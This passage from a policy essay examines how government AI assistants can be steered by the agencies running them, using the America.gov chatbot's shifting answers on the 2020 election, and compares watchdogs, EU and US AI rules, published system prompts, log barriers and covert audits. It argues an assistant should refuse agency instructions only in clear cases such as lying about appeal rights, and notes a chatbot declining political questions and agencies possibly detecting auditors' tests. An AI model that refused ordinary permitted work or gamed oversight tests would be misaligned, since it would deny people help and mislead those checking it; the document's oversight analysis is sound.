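An agency's assistant can also face a conflict between the state, whose laws and records outlast elections, and the politicians currently running it. America.gov faced this conflict within hours of its launch.

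Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the America.gov chatbot, when asked about the 2020 election, replied that official federal sources didn't show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. It also said that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. President Trump has long claimed that he won in 2020 and has often talked about a third term. While he was still speaking at the launch event, the site began declining "political questions", including whether he had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

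The next morning, a reporter asked the chatbot who had won in 2020, and it replied, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." But it told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232, according to Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*. By that afternoon the first reporter was getting the original answer again. The chatbot also kept contradicting the president on other subjects. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it rejected his claim that the country had its worst inflation ever under Biden.

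Nobody outside the government seems to know why the answers changed. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information, and the General Services Administration, which runs the site, didn't immediately answer questions about the site's guardrails. The headline on Weissert's report blames the White House, while The Straits Times says it is unclear whether the administration had altered the settings.

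David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. The question may sit at the edge of what the model treats as too political, so that chance decides whether it answers. The site's two models, Gemini and Grok, may handle the question differently, or the site may have reused a stored answer. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that it could be chance, but thought the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

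Chance, or the mix of models, could easily explain why two colleagues got different answers on the same morning. It is a weaker explanation for why refusals began during the launch, just as reporters were publicising the embarrassing answers. A hurried change to the system prompt would fit that timing. But the original answers later returned, which could mean either that someone fixed an overcautious filter or reversed an attempt at censorship.

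If the chatbot is the government's instrument, the president may tell it not to discuss who won the election, and voters can judge him for that. If it is meant to act as an impartial official, it has to answer. Civil servants are right not to say who deserved to win, but the National Archives publishes the electoral votes, so the result is the kind of official information the site exists to provide.

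American procurement rules support the same conclusion. An executive order of July 2025 directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models should answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry. "Ideological neutrality" means that models should be nonpartisan, and that developers shouldn't deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

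A refusal to say who won an election fits poorly with truth-seeking, but it contains no false statement, so the government could argue that it complies with the rules. The rules also mainly constrain what agencies buy, so a model could pass every neutrality test when an agency buys it and then receive partisan instructions from that agency.

A government can also change a chatbot's answers by rewriting the sources it uses. America.gov, for example, relies on official sources. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised its page on vaccines and autism, which had said that studies showed no connection. Axios (2025) reported that the Washington Post had found that the CDC's career scientists hadn't been consulted. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee, but with an asterisk. A department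 spokesman said the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked America.gov 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, and found that it got some right and some wrong (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines. A chatbot that faithfully summarised a misleading official page would pass an accuracy test like the one for GOV.UK Chat.

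Someone who can't get the 2020 result from America.gov can find it elsewhere in seconds. Unexplained changes to the chatbot's answers will matter more once people use the site to apply for things. Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that the executive order that set up the site covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, but excludes tax filing, defence and intelligence. If a future administration wanted fewer people to claim a benefit, it could have the chatbot stop mentioning an exception that Congress wrote into the law. An official bound by the law would object, but a family that qualified under the exception might not know about the change.

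### How far does the comparison with doctors go?

Much of the case for an independent assistant comes from medicine, and the reasons for protecting patients mostly apply here too. The woman on Universal Credit depends on the department as a prisoner depends on the prison doctor, because nobody else can pay her the benefit. She has to reveal private facts to get useful help. She also can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one, and a bad one could cost her £5,100.

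The things that help a doctor resist an employer carry over much less well to a chatbot. A British prison doctor who falsifies a patient's record can lose their licence, and the prison can't give it back. That risk also helps the doctor refuse, because they can tell the governor that they aren't allowed to falsify records. A chatbot has no licence to lose and no professional body to consult or to discipline it. It can't resign or take its concerns to a newspaper. The developer's rules are the nearest substitute, but the developer is a company that sells to the agency and can revise those rules when it likes.

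On the other hand, a chatbot has no pension or career to protect, unlike the Navy nurse who refused to force-feed prisoners. Outsiders can also test a chatbot more thoroughly than they could test a doctor. They could ask it the partner question a thousand times, changing only the claimant's age or nationality, and compare the answers.

The largest difference between an AI assistant and a human professional is that many copies of the assistant run at once. A prison doctor who gives in to pressure harms their own patients, but colleagues elsewhere may still refuse. Changing one line in an assistant's system prompt can alter the answer for everyone who asks the same question that day, and another change can correct it just as quickly.

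It also changes the effect of a refusal. When the nurse refused, the Navy could assign the work to someone else and the prison kept running. If a model refused an instruction in every conversation at once, it would be more like a strike by the whole department, and claimants might go without help until officials found a replacement. That is a good reason to let an assistant refuse only in clear cases, such as an order to lie about appeal rights, and to leave disputes about how generous a benefit should be to people whom voters can remove.

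## What has made watchdogs inside government independent, and did it hold?

If a chatbot should refuse only clearly unlawful instructions, people have to catch everything else an agency gets wrong. Governments already employ watchdogs to do this, and some are part of the organisations they check. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which is in the same department as the IRS, made the 2026 findings on the IRS's collection chatbot and on the addresses the IRS gave ICE.

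A watchdog's independence has several parts, and the law can grant some without the others. An office may be free to publish whatever it likes but depend on the agency for its budget, or have a secure budget but no right to see the agency's files. Independent legal advice is easy to overlook, but a watchdog that has to ask the agency's lawyers what its powers are may get a narrow interpretation of them.

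The table compares the US Taxpayer Advocate, the American inspectors general whom the president appoints, and the Dutch National Ombudsman.

| | Taxpayer Advocate | Inspectors general | Dutch ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | Treasury Secretary | President, with the Senate's consent | Lower house of parliament, for six years |
| Who can remove them? | Treasury Secretary | President, after giving Congress notice and reasons | Lower house, on grounds listed in law |
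| Who pays? | The IRS, from its own funding | Congress, usually through a separate budget line | Parliament, separately from the ministries |
| Whose lawyers advise them? | Mostly the IRS's | Their own | Their own |
| Can they see the agency's records? | Yes, but the Advocate wants clearer rights | Yes, with few exceptions | Yes, officials must supply them |
| Does the agency learn who complained? | Not if the Advocate withholds it | Not normally | Yes, so that it can respond |
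| Can they halt an action? | Yes, but IRS leaders can overrule them | No | No |
| Can they publish criticism? | Yes, directly to Congress | Yes, and the agency may add comments | Yes |

### The Taxpayer Advocate

The Advocate's office grew out of a complaints programme that the IRS started in 1977. The IRS put an ombudsman in charge two years later, but the programme's local staff still reported to ordinary IRS managers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taxpayer Advocate Service* (2022). Congress has since strengthened the office several times. In 1998 it barred anyone who had worked for the IRS in the previous two years from becoming the Advocate, and barred the Advocate from working for the IRS for five years after leaving the office.

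The National Taxpayer Advocate reports to the IRS commissioner under the U.S. Code (2015). But her annual report goes straight to two committees of Congress without prior review by the IRS or the Treasury, according to Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate Releases 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Her local advocates may also choose not to tell the IRS that someone contacted them or what that person said, but the law leaves this to their discretion, so taxpayers can't insist on it.

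Her most unusual power is to give the IRS orders. Suppose the IRS rejects the car salesman's deduction for his MBA, then seizes his bank account, leaving him unable to pay his rent. Section 7811 of the tax code, *Taxpayer Assistance Orders* in the U.S. Code (2016), lets the Advocate issue an order if he faces a "significant hardship". That includes an immediate threat of adverse action, a delay of more than 30 days, significant costs, or lasting harm. If an IRS employee has ignored the agency's published guidance, the Advocate must weigh these factors in the way most favourable to the taxpayer.

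The order could require the IRS to release the salesman's money by a certain date. It could also make the IRS reconsider his deduction, but it couldn't make the IRS allow it.

Only the Advocate, the IRS commissioner and the deputy commissioner can change or cancel an order, and whoever does so must give the Advocate written reasons. Before 1996, a district director could cancel one too, so the manager whose office had seized the money could have blocked its return.

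According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the office received 229,760 cases in the 2025 financial year and issued 95 orders, or about one for every 2,400 cases. The IRS complied with 73 orders, and with another two after the Advocate changed them. The office withdrew nine, and eleven were still pending. The IRS therefore complied with 75 of the 84 orders that had reached an outcome, and the figures include no orders cancelled by the commissioner.

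The office usually gets the IRS to act by asking. It sent the agency more than 223,800 ordinary requests for action that year, and most of the orders went to a division that had failed to act on a request. The requests probably work better because the IRS knows that an order can follow.

An order is less useful when the agency can't carry it out. For a time during the pandemic, the office held back from issuing orders because the IRS couldn't comply with most of them. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of orders per year ranged from 96 to 4,062.

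On wider problems, the Advocate mostly makes recommendations. The IRS agreed to 42 of the 77 recommendations in her 2024 report, or 55%, according to the Taxpayer Advocacy Panel's *National Taxpayer Advocate releases the FY 2026 objectives report* (2025). Some agreements are only partial. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *2025 ARC Report Card* (2026) records that the IRS agreed in part to expand the automated processing of amended returns.

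The National Taxpayer Advocate thinks her office needs more independence. In the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, she asks Congress to confirm that she may hire her own lawyers and make her own staffing decisions, and to clarify her right to see files and attend meetings. She also wants Congress to repeal a rule that pauses the IRS's legal time limits while her office considers a taxpayer's application for help, which can give the IRS longer to collect the taxpayer's debt.

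### Inspectors general

American statutes provide for more than 70 federal inspectors general, 36 of them appointed by the president, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a research organisation. They audit their agency's programmes and investigate misconduct. They report to both the agency head and Congress, so an agency can't easily hide a bad finding. If an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the agency head must pass the report to Congress within seven days.

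Inspectors general can't order an agency to do anything. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) told the IRS that the IRS had matched immigrants' addresses carelessly, but by then ICE had held the data for months. TIGTA could not have blocked the transfer even if it had known in time.

Between October 2025 and March 2026, TIGTA issued 17 audit and inspection reports despite having fewer staff. The IRS agreed to nearly all the recommendations that TIGTA describes from that period. However, the IRS can agree to a correction without making it, and TIGTA also has to keep a list of those not yet made.

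The financial value of inspectors general's work is harder to measure. They returned $18 for every dollar spent on them in the 2024 financial year, according to House Oversight Democrats (2025), but such totals can include money that nobody recovered. TIGTA credits its investigators with $722 million over the six months, of which $564 million is IRS money "protected against malicious loss". They recovered $117 million in funds and property, and courts ordered another $42 million in fines, penalties and restitution.

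TIGTA's other headline figure is also inflated. The letter introducing its report gives 881 completed investigations, but 881 is the number of complaints it closed. The tables show that it closed 453 full investigations.

### Ombudsmen

An ombudsman investigates complaints from the public about officials, normally for free. The best-known international standard is the Venice Principles, a set of 25 that the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law adopted in 2019. Under these principles:

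- parliament should preferably choose the ombudsman by a large majority
- a single term of at least seven years is best, so that the ombudsman doesn't need to please anyone to be reappointed
- the law should list the only grounds for removal, such as misconduct or incapacity
- the ombudsman needs enough money, and unrestricted access to the relevant documents and databases
- the ombudsman can start an investigation without a complaint, and can legally demand that officials respond to recommendations.

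The Dutch office meets most of these standards, and the constitution protects it. Its main weakness is that the six-year term is renewable. Parliament reappointed the current ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, in 2021.

The Principles require officials to answer a recommendation but not to follow it. This is partly a trade-off. If ombudsmen could issue binding rulings, agencies would have more reason to use lawyers to defend themselves, and the process would become more like a court's. An ombudsman who can only recommend can work quickly and informally, but an agency that doesn't mind bad publicity can refuse to follow the advice.

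### What ombudsmen found when they examined automation

In the Australian state of New South Wales, the agency that collects unpaid fines used software to issue garnishee orders, which require a bank to hand over money from someone's account. Orders rose from fewer than 7,000 in the 2011 financial year to more than 1.6 million in 2019. People complained to the state's ombudsman that the orders had emptied their accounts, sometimes taking the benefits they lived on.

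The agency changed the system to leave a minimum amount in each account and to exclude people it identified as vulnerable. The ombudsman then asked whether the software was legal at all. In a report to the state parliament in November 2021, he published a barrister's advice that it hadn't been, because the law gave the decision to an official and no official had made it. By then the agency had an official approving the orders in batches, but the barrister thought this might still not be enough.

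This was a good result for an office that can only recommend. The early complaints were about hardship, and an agency dealing with them one by one might never have looked at the legal basis for the whole system.

Australia's national ombudsman did less well with Robodebt. His office investigated in early 2017, while the scheme was still new, and found that it was hard to use and poorly explained. The first letters to benefit recipients left out the phone number of the team that could help them. The government accepted all the recommendations and improved the letters. But the ombudsman didn't say that the debts were unlawful, and ministers used the report to defend the scheme, which continued for more than two years.

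In 2023, a royal commission found that the departments running Robodebt had misled the ombudsman's investigators. The ombudsman could already legally demand documents, but that power is less useful when officials choose what to mention and investigators don't know what else exists. The commission recommended legally requiring departments to help the ombudsman, and the government put forward a bill to do so.

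The same office was much more direct in August 2025, when it found that the government had cancelled 964 jobseekers' payments through a partly automated system. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 so that officials had to consider whether a cancellation was appropriate, but nobody had updated the system to match. The government paused these cancellations in July 2024, more than two years after the law changed.

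In the Netherlands, the national ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, reported in August 2017 on 232 families whose childcare benefit the tax authority had stopped. He found that the authority had treated them far too harshly and recommended that it apologise and compensate them. The families waited more than two years for compensation, until journalists, members of parliament and an official committee had taken up the case. His report dealt with how officials had treated the families, and the authority's risk model became public only later.

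In 2021, he published guidance on how public bodies should use data and algorithms, under a title that means "A citizen is not a dataset". He asked these bodies to explain their systems in terms people can understand and to give people a way to correct mistakes. Like his other recommendations, the guidance isn't binding.

### The removals of January 2025

President Trump dismissed inspectors general in his first term and gave little explanation beyond a loss of confidence. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring presidents to give it "detailed and case-specific reasons" for a removal, in addition to the 30 days' notice already required, Law & Crime reports.

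On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Cornett (2025), in *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump*, counts 18 agencies, while other sources count 17 or 19. Among cabinet departments, only Justice and Homeland Security kept their inspectors general.

Eight of the inspectors general Trump fired sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that he had broken the law, but refused to reinstate them. Even if she had, he could have notified Congress and removed them again 30 days later. She held that losing 30 days of work isn't the kind of irreparable harm that justifies reinstatement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

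Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled in another dispute about the president's power to remove officials. The case resumed in July 2026, when she told both sides to prepare for a ruling without a trial, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The former inspectors general have also asked for back pay, which they may still win.

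These rules were always weak protection, because the president could remove an inspector general for any reason as long as he stated it. The rules relied on Congress to object during the 30 days. Under the Venice Principles, by contrast, a president or minister who disliked an ombudsman's work couldn't remove the ombudsman.

The offices the inspectors general left behind now issue fewer reports. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* found that those in cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and about a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 financial year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024, on average. A government shutdown in October and November 2025 may explain part of the fall. But Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that the offices had also lost more than 19% of their staff on average since December 2024, so much of the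 fall will probably last.

The president's proposed 2027 budget would cut these offices' funding by an average of 12% from 2024 levels, according to Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs*. Congress may refuse, since it rejected many of the deep agency cuts he requested for 2026 (Government Executive, 2026).

The White House budget office also cut off money to the council that trains inspectors general, reviews their work and publishes their reports, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*. The council was still operating in July 2026.

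### Three offices at Homeland Security

In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security moved to close three offices that took complaints about it and to dismiss nearly all their staff. One investigated civil rights violations across the department, another handled complaints from immigration detainees, and the third helped people who had problems with their visa or citizenship applications. The department argued that the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement.

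Physicians for Human Rights had called for a detention ombudsman in 2011, and Congress created one in 2019. Congress had set up all three offices by law, so the department couldn't legally abolish them on its own. After advocacy groups sued in April 2025, the department said the offices would remain and carry out the duties the law requires, with far fewer people. It's unclear how many complaints they now investigate. Detainees may still be able to submit complaints, but a few employees can't inspect detention centres across the country.

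The department still has an inspector general, but he has had trouble getting cooperation. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* quotes an inspector general, apparently this one, telling Congress in March 2026 that his agency's "intransigence is impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications."

The Taxpayer Advocate has fared better, although the Treasury Secretary could dismiss her more easily than the president could lawfully dismiss an inspector general. In June 2026, she was still telling Congress that people who needed the IRS's help "often struggled to get it" (Bramwell, 2026, *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*). Her office may be safer because members of Congress use it themselves. They referred 46,099 constituents' tax problems to it in the 2025 financial year, and would quickly notice if it closed. It also probably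 makes fewer enemies because it doesn't investigate officials for misconduct.

### Has the agency captured its watchdog?

Some critics say the Taxpayer Advocate can't be truly independent, because she and her staff are IRS employees. They would abolish the office and spend the money on training ordinary IRS staff to solve problems. Nina Olson, a former Advocate, accepted that the arrangement causes tension and even conflict, but thought it could work if her staff examined each case independently and remained advocates for the taxpayer. Working inside the agency also helps the staff, because they know which part of the IRS has a missing refund and how to get it sent.

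Her office has publicly criticized the IRS, which is evidence that the agency hasn't captured it. But the evidence is incomplete, because we can't see the criticisms that staff decided not to make. A separate employer wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since prison clinicians in New York worked for a separate health department and still sometimes took the security staff's side.

The evidence is stronger that some of the new inspectors general have been captured by the officials they oversee. Eleven current and former employees told NOTUS that certain appointees had promoted the president and his officials in ways that violated their offices' independence. Eleven people are too few to represent dozens of offices, and those who left may have had other grievances.

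CREW, a group that campaigns against government corruption, reports in *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* that Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general for Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. She replaced one of the officials who sued. By July 2026, she also chaired the council of inspectors general, whose integrity committee handles complaints against its members. That month, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to her about "significant failures" that government auditors had found in the integrity committee's work. The rule that kept recent IRS employees out of the Advocate's job would have blocked a similar appointment, though none of this shows that Mason is biased.

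### Slow remedies

An independent watchdog can still be too slow to help. The Taxpayer Advocate's office took an average of 110 days to close a case in the 2024 financial year, up from 85 in 2020, according to TIGTA's *Improvements to Taxpayer Advocate Case Processing Would Result in Better Customer Service* (2025). The auditors read 163 closed cases and found that staff had contacted the taxpayer late in 103 of them. But the office had fully dealt with the problem in 159 of the 163.

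In 2024 the office had 893 case advocates, many of whom were giving or receiving training, and it closed 232,504 cases, or about 260 per advocate. It also had a backlog of 14,000 requests that nobody had entered in its system. It has since grouped similar cases, and expects advocates to handle about 65,000 fewer cases a year as a result.

The office changed how it measures its deadline for first contacting a taxpayer, which made it look faster without helping anyone. The deadline used to run from the day the request arrived. It now runs from the day an advocate gets the case, so someone can wait several weeks before it starts. The Social Security Administration similarly made its phone waits look shorter by counting most callbacks as no wait at all.

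Some of the delay is the IRS's fault. In fiscal year 2025, the IRS took an average of 630 days to resolve identity theft victims' cases, and the Advocate can't order it to hire more staff.

### Who never complains

Watchdogs that wait for complaints mostly help people who know they exist. One in five of the Taxpayer Advocate's cases comes through a member of Congress. In 2022, when the office was overwhelmed, it stopped accepting certain cases about delayed paper returns unless a congressional office had sent them. Taxpayers with those cases could get the Advocate's help only if they knew to contact their representative first.

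The IRS also had a panel of public volunteers, the Taxpayer Advocacy Panel, that passed on complaints about its service. The panel suspended its work in February 2026 and stopped accepting new concerns.

Automation makes this worse when people can't see it. A person with an empty bank account knows something has gone wrong, but an asylum seeker may never learn that an AI summarized their interview. To oversee such systems, a watchdog has to know which ones exist and be able to investigate them without waiting for a complaint.

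The New South Wales ombudsman commissioned researchers to survey the state's public bodies and search public documents for automated systems. In 2024, the researchers reported 275 systems that agencies and councils were using or planning. The survey was voluntary, so the real number is probably higher.

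## Which safeguards could make a government assistant more independent?

Some laws already require agencies to disclose the AI systems they use, which helps watchdogs find those systems. But the strictest requirements are for software that helps decide cases, and they mostly don't cover a chatbot that only explains the rules. Any further protection has to come from how the assistant is set up, or from advisers outside the agency.

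### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. These include deciding who gets essential benefits, judging the reliability of evidence for the police, and helping officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications. Before using such a system, a public body has to assess which groups the system could harm and what they can do if something goes wrong. It also has to tell people when it uses the system on their case. Under Article 86, someone harmed by the decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played in it, even if an official had the final say.

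Most of this isn't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by that date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design. An agency could launch a benefits system in November 2027 and have almost three years to comply. The right to an explanation formally took effect in August 2026, but people probably can't use it before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules defining those don't apply until then.

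The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) that several countries also hadn't appointed the authorities that will enforce the rules.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the high-risk rules don't cover a chatbot that answers applicants' common questions or guides them to the right form. They do cover a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about someone's eligibility for care benefits, as well as software like Germany's accent test. Tools that translate applications or write neutral summaries of interviews are exempt. The British asylum summariser would probably be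 exempt too if Britain were still in the EU. A summariser loses the exemption if it adds things the applicant didn't say, but classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so it's unclear whether accidental errors would count.

The draft could discourage agencies from making their assistants more useful. The high-risk rules don't cover an assistant that only lists the benefits for carers, but they may cover one that works out whether a particular carer qualifies, because the European Commission treats even an invitation to a health screening as high-risk if the system checks eligibility first. An agency that wanted to avoid the paperwork could limit its assistant to general information, and the carer might never hear about the extra £200 a month.

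Under a lighter duty that has applied since 2 August 2026, developers must design chatbots to tell people that they are talking to AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list public-service chatbots among the examples. Calling the software an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms and conditions isn't enough. AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they act. This is relevant to dual loyalty, but an agent that files a claimant's form could name the claimant even though the agency wrote its instructions.

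The duty doesn't cover translation tools. It also exempts systems that the law authorises to investigate crimes, unless the public can use them to report crimes. If an EU country's law allowed it, police there could therefore use an AI persona that posed as a prisoner without ever disclosing that it was software.

Outside the AI Act, the rules differ in whether they cover a chatbot that only informs:

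| Rule | Main duty | Covers a chatbot that only informs? |
|---|---|---|
| EU disclosure rule | Tell people they are talking to AI | Yes |
| EU high-risk rules | Assess harm to rights, explain decisions | No |
| EU data protection rule on automated decisions | Offer human review of decisions made solely by software | No |
| UK algorithm register | Publish a description of the tool | Yes |
| UK equality duty | Consider the effect on different groups | Yes |
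| US high-impact AI rules | Test the system, offer appeals | Usually not |

The data protection rule is slightly broader than it looks. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An eligibility score that officials almost always follow might count too, but a chatbot's explanation of the rules wouldn't.

Britain's register, which includes GOV.UK Chat, covers central government tools that talk to the public or significantly influence decisions. But it is based on government policy rather than a statute, and the Home Office left asylum tools off it for months without a penalty. The EU will have a database of high-risk systems, but the public won't be able to see the entries for policing, migration and asylum.

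The equality duty is stronger because people can enforce it in court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken it by failing to check whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. An agency that never tested its chatbot on questions from people with poor English might lose a similar case. However, the duty only requires agencies to consider such effects, not to prevent them.

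In the United States, a White House memo of April 2025 sets the rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Agencies had a year to test these systems, assess their impact and give people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and a president can withdraw the memo without Congress's approval.

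### An operator that doesn't decide cases

Aviation has a good precedent for separating help from punishment. In 1975 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, began asking pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots were wary of admitting them to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA pays for the system.

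A benefits department could pay another public body to run its assistant, write the system prompt and hold the logs. GOV.UK Chat already works roughly like this. This arrangement requires the government to fund an additional team, and the other body can't see a claimant's file, so the assistant can't explain why a payment stopped.

The department could still control the answers by writing vague guidance, since the assistant would depend on the department's pages. The department could also keep the useful functions for its own agent. If GOV.UK Chat starts handing users to departments' agents, the separation would end at the handover, perhaps without the user noticing.

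### A barrier between help and enforcement

Separation does little if the agency can get the logs on request. A law could forbid agencies from using help conversations to investigate or penalise the people who had them. Parliament would have to pass it, and the data protection regulator could enforce it.

FAA rules contain such a barrier but make exceptions for accidents and crimes. If a pilot's report to NASA describes a crime, NASA passes it on with the pilot's name attached. A benefits assistant couldn't copy that exception, because knowingly hiding earnings from the department is a crime, and claimants who have done it are among those who most need advice.

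Even a strong safeguard can be removed in an emergency. American law forbids officials to use people's census answers against them, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942. In 1943, the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

Deleting logs early is therefore the safest option, but it makes the quality of answers harder to check. It could also leave people unable to prove that they relied on a wrong answer. The operator could solve the second problem by giving each user a digitally signed copy of their log, which would show that nobody had altered the text.

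An agency could get around the barrier by investigating everyone who opened the page about undeclared income, or by asking claimants to hand over their own copies of their conversations. The law would have to forbid both. No government seems to have a barrier written for chatbot conversations.

### Published instructions

The operator could publish the assistant's system prompt and a dated list of every change to it. Anthropic already publishes the prompts for its consumer apps, and xAI has published Grok's since May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. No government seems to publish the full prompt and change history of a live public assistant. Readers could have used such a history to check whether someone edited America.gov's instructions during its launch.

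Publishing costs almost nothing, but it might help people trick the chatbot, so the operator could show the details of its security filters only to an auditor.

An operator can shape answers outside the prompt as well as in it. It could remove a prompt instruction to avoid discussing appeals, but still use a filter to delete sentences about appeals or set the search system to rank the appeals page last. An agency could also publish one prompt and run another. An auditor would therefore need access to the running system and to the list of pages it searches. Even then, the auditor would learn less from a prompt than from a published decision tree.

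### What the assistant has to tell people

A regulator could write a fixed opening notice for every agency. For an assistant that a benefits department runs itself, the notice might read: "This is AI. The department that decides your claim runs it. Staff can read this chat and use it to investigate you." The EU requires only the first sentence. GOV.UK Chat's opening screens and the Essex police privacy notice cover parts of the rest, but no agency seems to put all of this information above the chat.

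The notice would cost little, but it would scare off some people with innocent questions. Agencies could weaken it with small print or softer wording, and regular users will stop reading it. The European Commission suggests repeating the disclosure in long voice conversations, particularly when the system's role changes. That would help most when an assistant stops explaining a rule and starts collecting information for the claimant's file.

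A second duty would require the assistant to mention the right to challenge a decision, the deadline and a source of free advice whenever someone describes a refusal, a penalty or a debt. British benefit decision letters already have to explain the right to appeal, so this would extend an existing rule to chatbots. The duty does not seem to be applied to chatbots in practice. The main burden would be handling more appeals.

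An agency could comply with the referral duty by adding a link below a long answer, where few people would see it. The government could also undermine the duty by cutting the advice charity's funding until it can't answer its phone, which would leave people no better off than a helpline with a 45-minute wait.

### Tests that look like ordinary users

Auditors can check all of this by posing as ordinary users and asking questions. New York's comptroller and the US tax inspectors have tested chatbots with their own questions. A national auditor or ombudsman could do this regularly, with welfare advisers writing the questions and marking the answers.

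Auditing the assistant's answers would be cheap. If advisers marked 500 answers every three months, at ten minutes each, the work would take about 333 hours a year and cost about £20,000 at £60 an hour. If 1% of the assistant's answers were bad in a particular way, a sample of 500 would have a 99% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^500). If only one in a thousand were, the chance would fall to 39%, so the auditors would need to concentrate on the situations where mistakes do most harm.

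The agency could try to recognise the auditors' tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years, running cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Cheating is easier with a chatbot that requires a login, because the agency can spot test accounts that have no real claims behind them. Auditors could recruit real claimants to ask some of the questions, and protect them if a question triggers an investigation. They should also change the questions each time, or the operator could fix only the answers it expects them to check.

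### The power to suspend

Data protection regulators can sometimes stop an agency's software, which most watchdogs can't do. In March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Regulators can use the same power against public bodies, but it only covers misuse of personal data, and a chatbot can give harmful advice without breaking data protection law. No ombudsman seems to have the power to suspend a government assistant for bad answers.

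Suspending an assistant mainly harms the people who lose the service. An ombudsman should therefore be able to order something narrower, such as restoring last month's version or replacing the answers on one topic with the number of a staffed phone line. The order should take effect at once and expire after a few weeks unless a court extends it.

An agency could get around an order by relaunching the same assistant under a new name, unless the order applied to the advice instead of the product. A minister could also replace the ombudsman if the legal protections for the role were too weak.

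### Help on the person's side

Charities and legal aid groups can advise solely in the claimant's interest, as an agency's assistant can't, and some now use AI themselves.

Citizens Advice has used Caddy, a tool that searches trusted guidance and drafts an answer for an adviser. A supervisor checks the draft before the adviser uses it. The government reports that in a trial of about 1,000 calls, roughly 80% of the drafts needed no changes and advisers got their answers in about half the time. These results are encouraging, but a busy supervisor can approve an answer that leaves something out, and the trial didn't measure whether clients received more of what they were due. Caddy also isn't wholly independent of the state, because a government team built it.

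In a 2024 American study, Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave legal aid workers access to AI tools, and about 90% of participants reported being more productive. This is weak evidence of quality, because people can feel productive while making mistakes. Both studies used older models, so the drafts would probably be better now.

Tools that people use without an adviser are riskier. DoNotPay, an American company, sold what it called a robot lawyer. The Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether its output was as good as a lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. A charity has less reason to exaggerate, but it could also offer an untested tool if it can't afford testing.

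Funding is probably the biggest obstacle to an independent assistant. The Legal Services Corporation, the main federal funder of legal aid in the United States, gives grants for technology. But Congress bars its grantees from representing most immigrants without legal status, even with money from other sources. So the people with the most to fear from a government chatbot may be unable to use an independent one funded this way.

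Agencies accept some work from outside tools. GetCalFresh, a website that Code for America built without AI, sent food aid applications to every county in California. It needed the cooperation of the state and the counties, and an agency could withdraw that cooperation from a tool that produced too many appeals. In Britain, the benefits department usually discusses a Universal Credit claim with an adviser only if the claimant has explicitly consented, and each consent covers one particular matter. An AI adviser would therefore struggle to manage a claim over several months.

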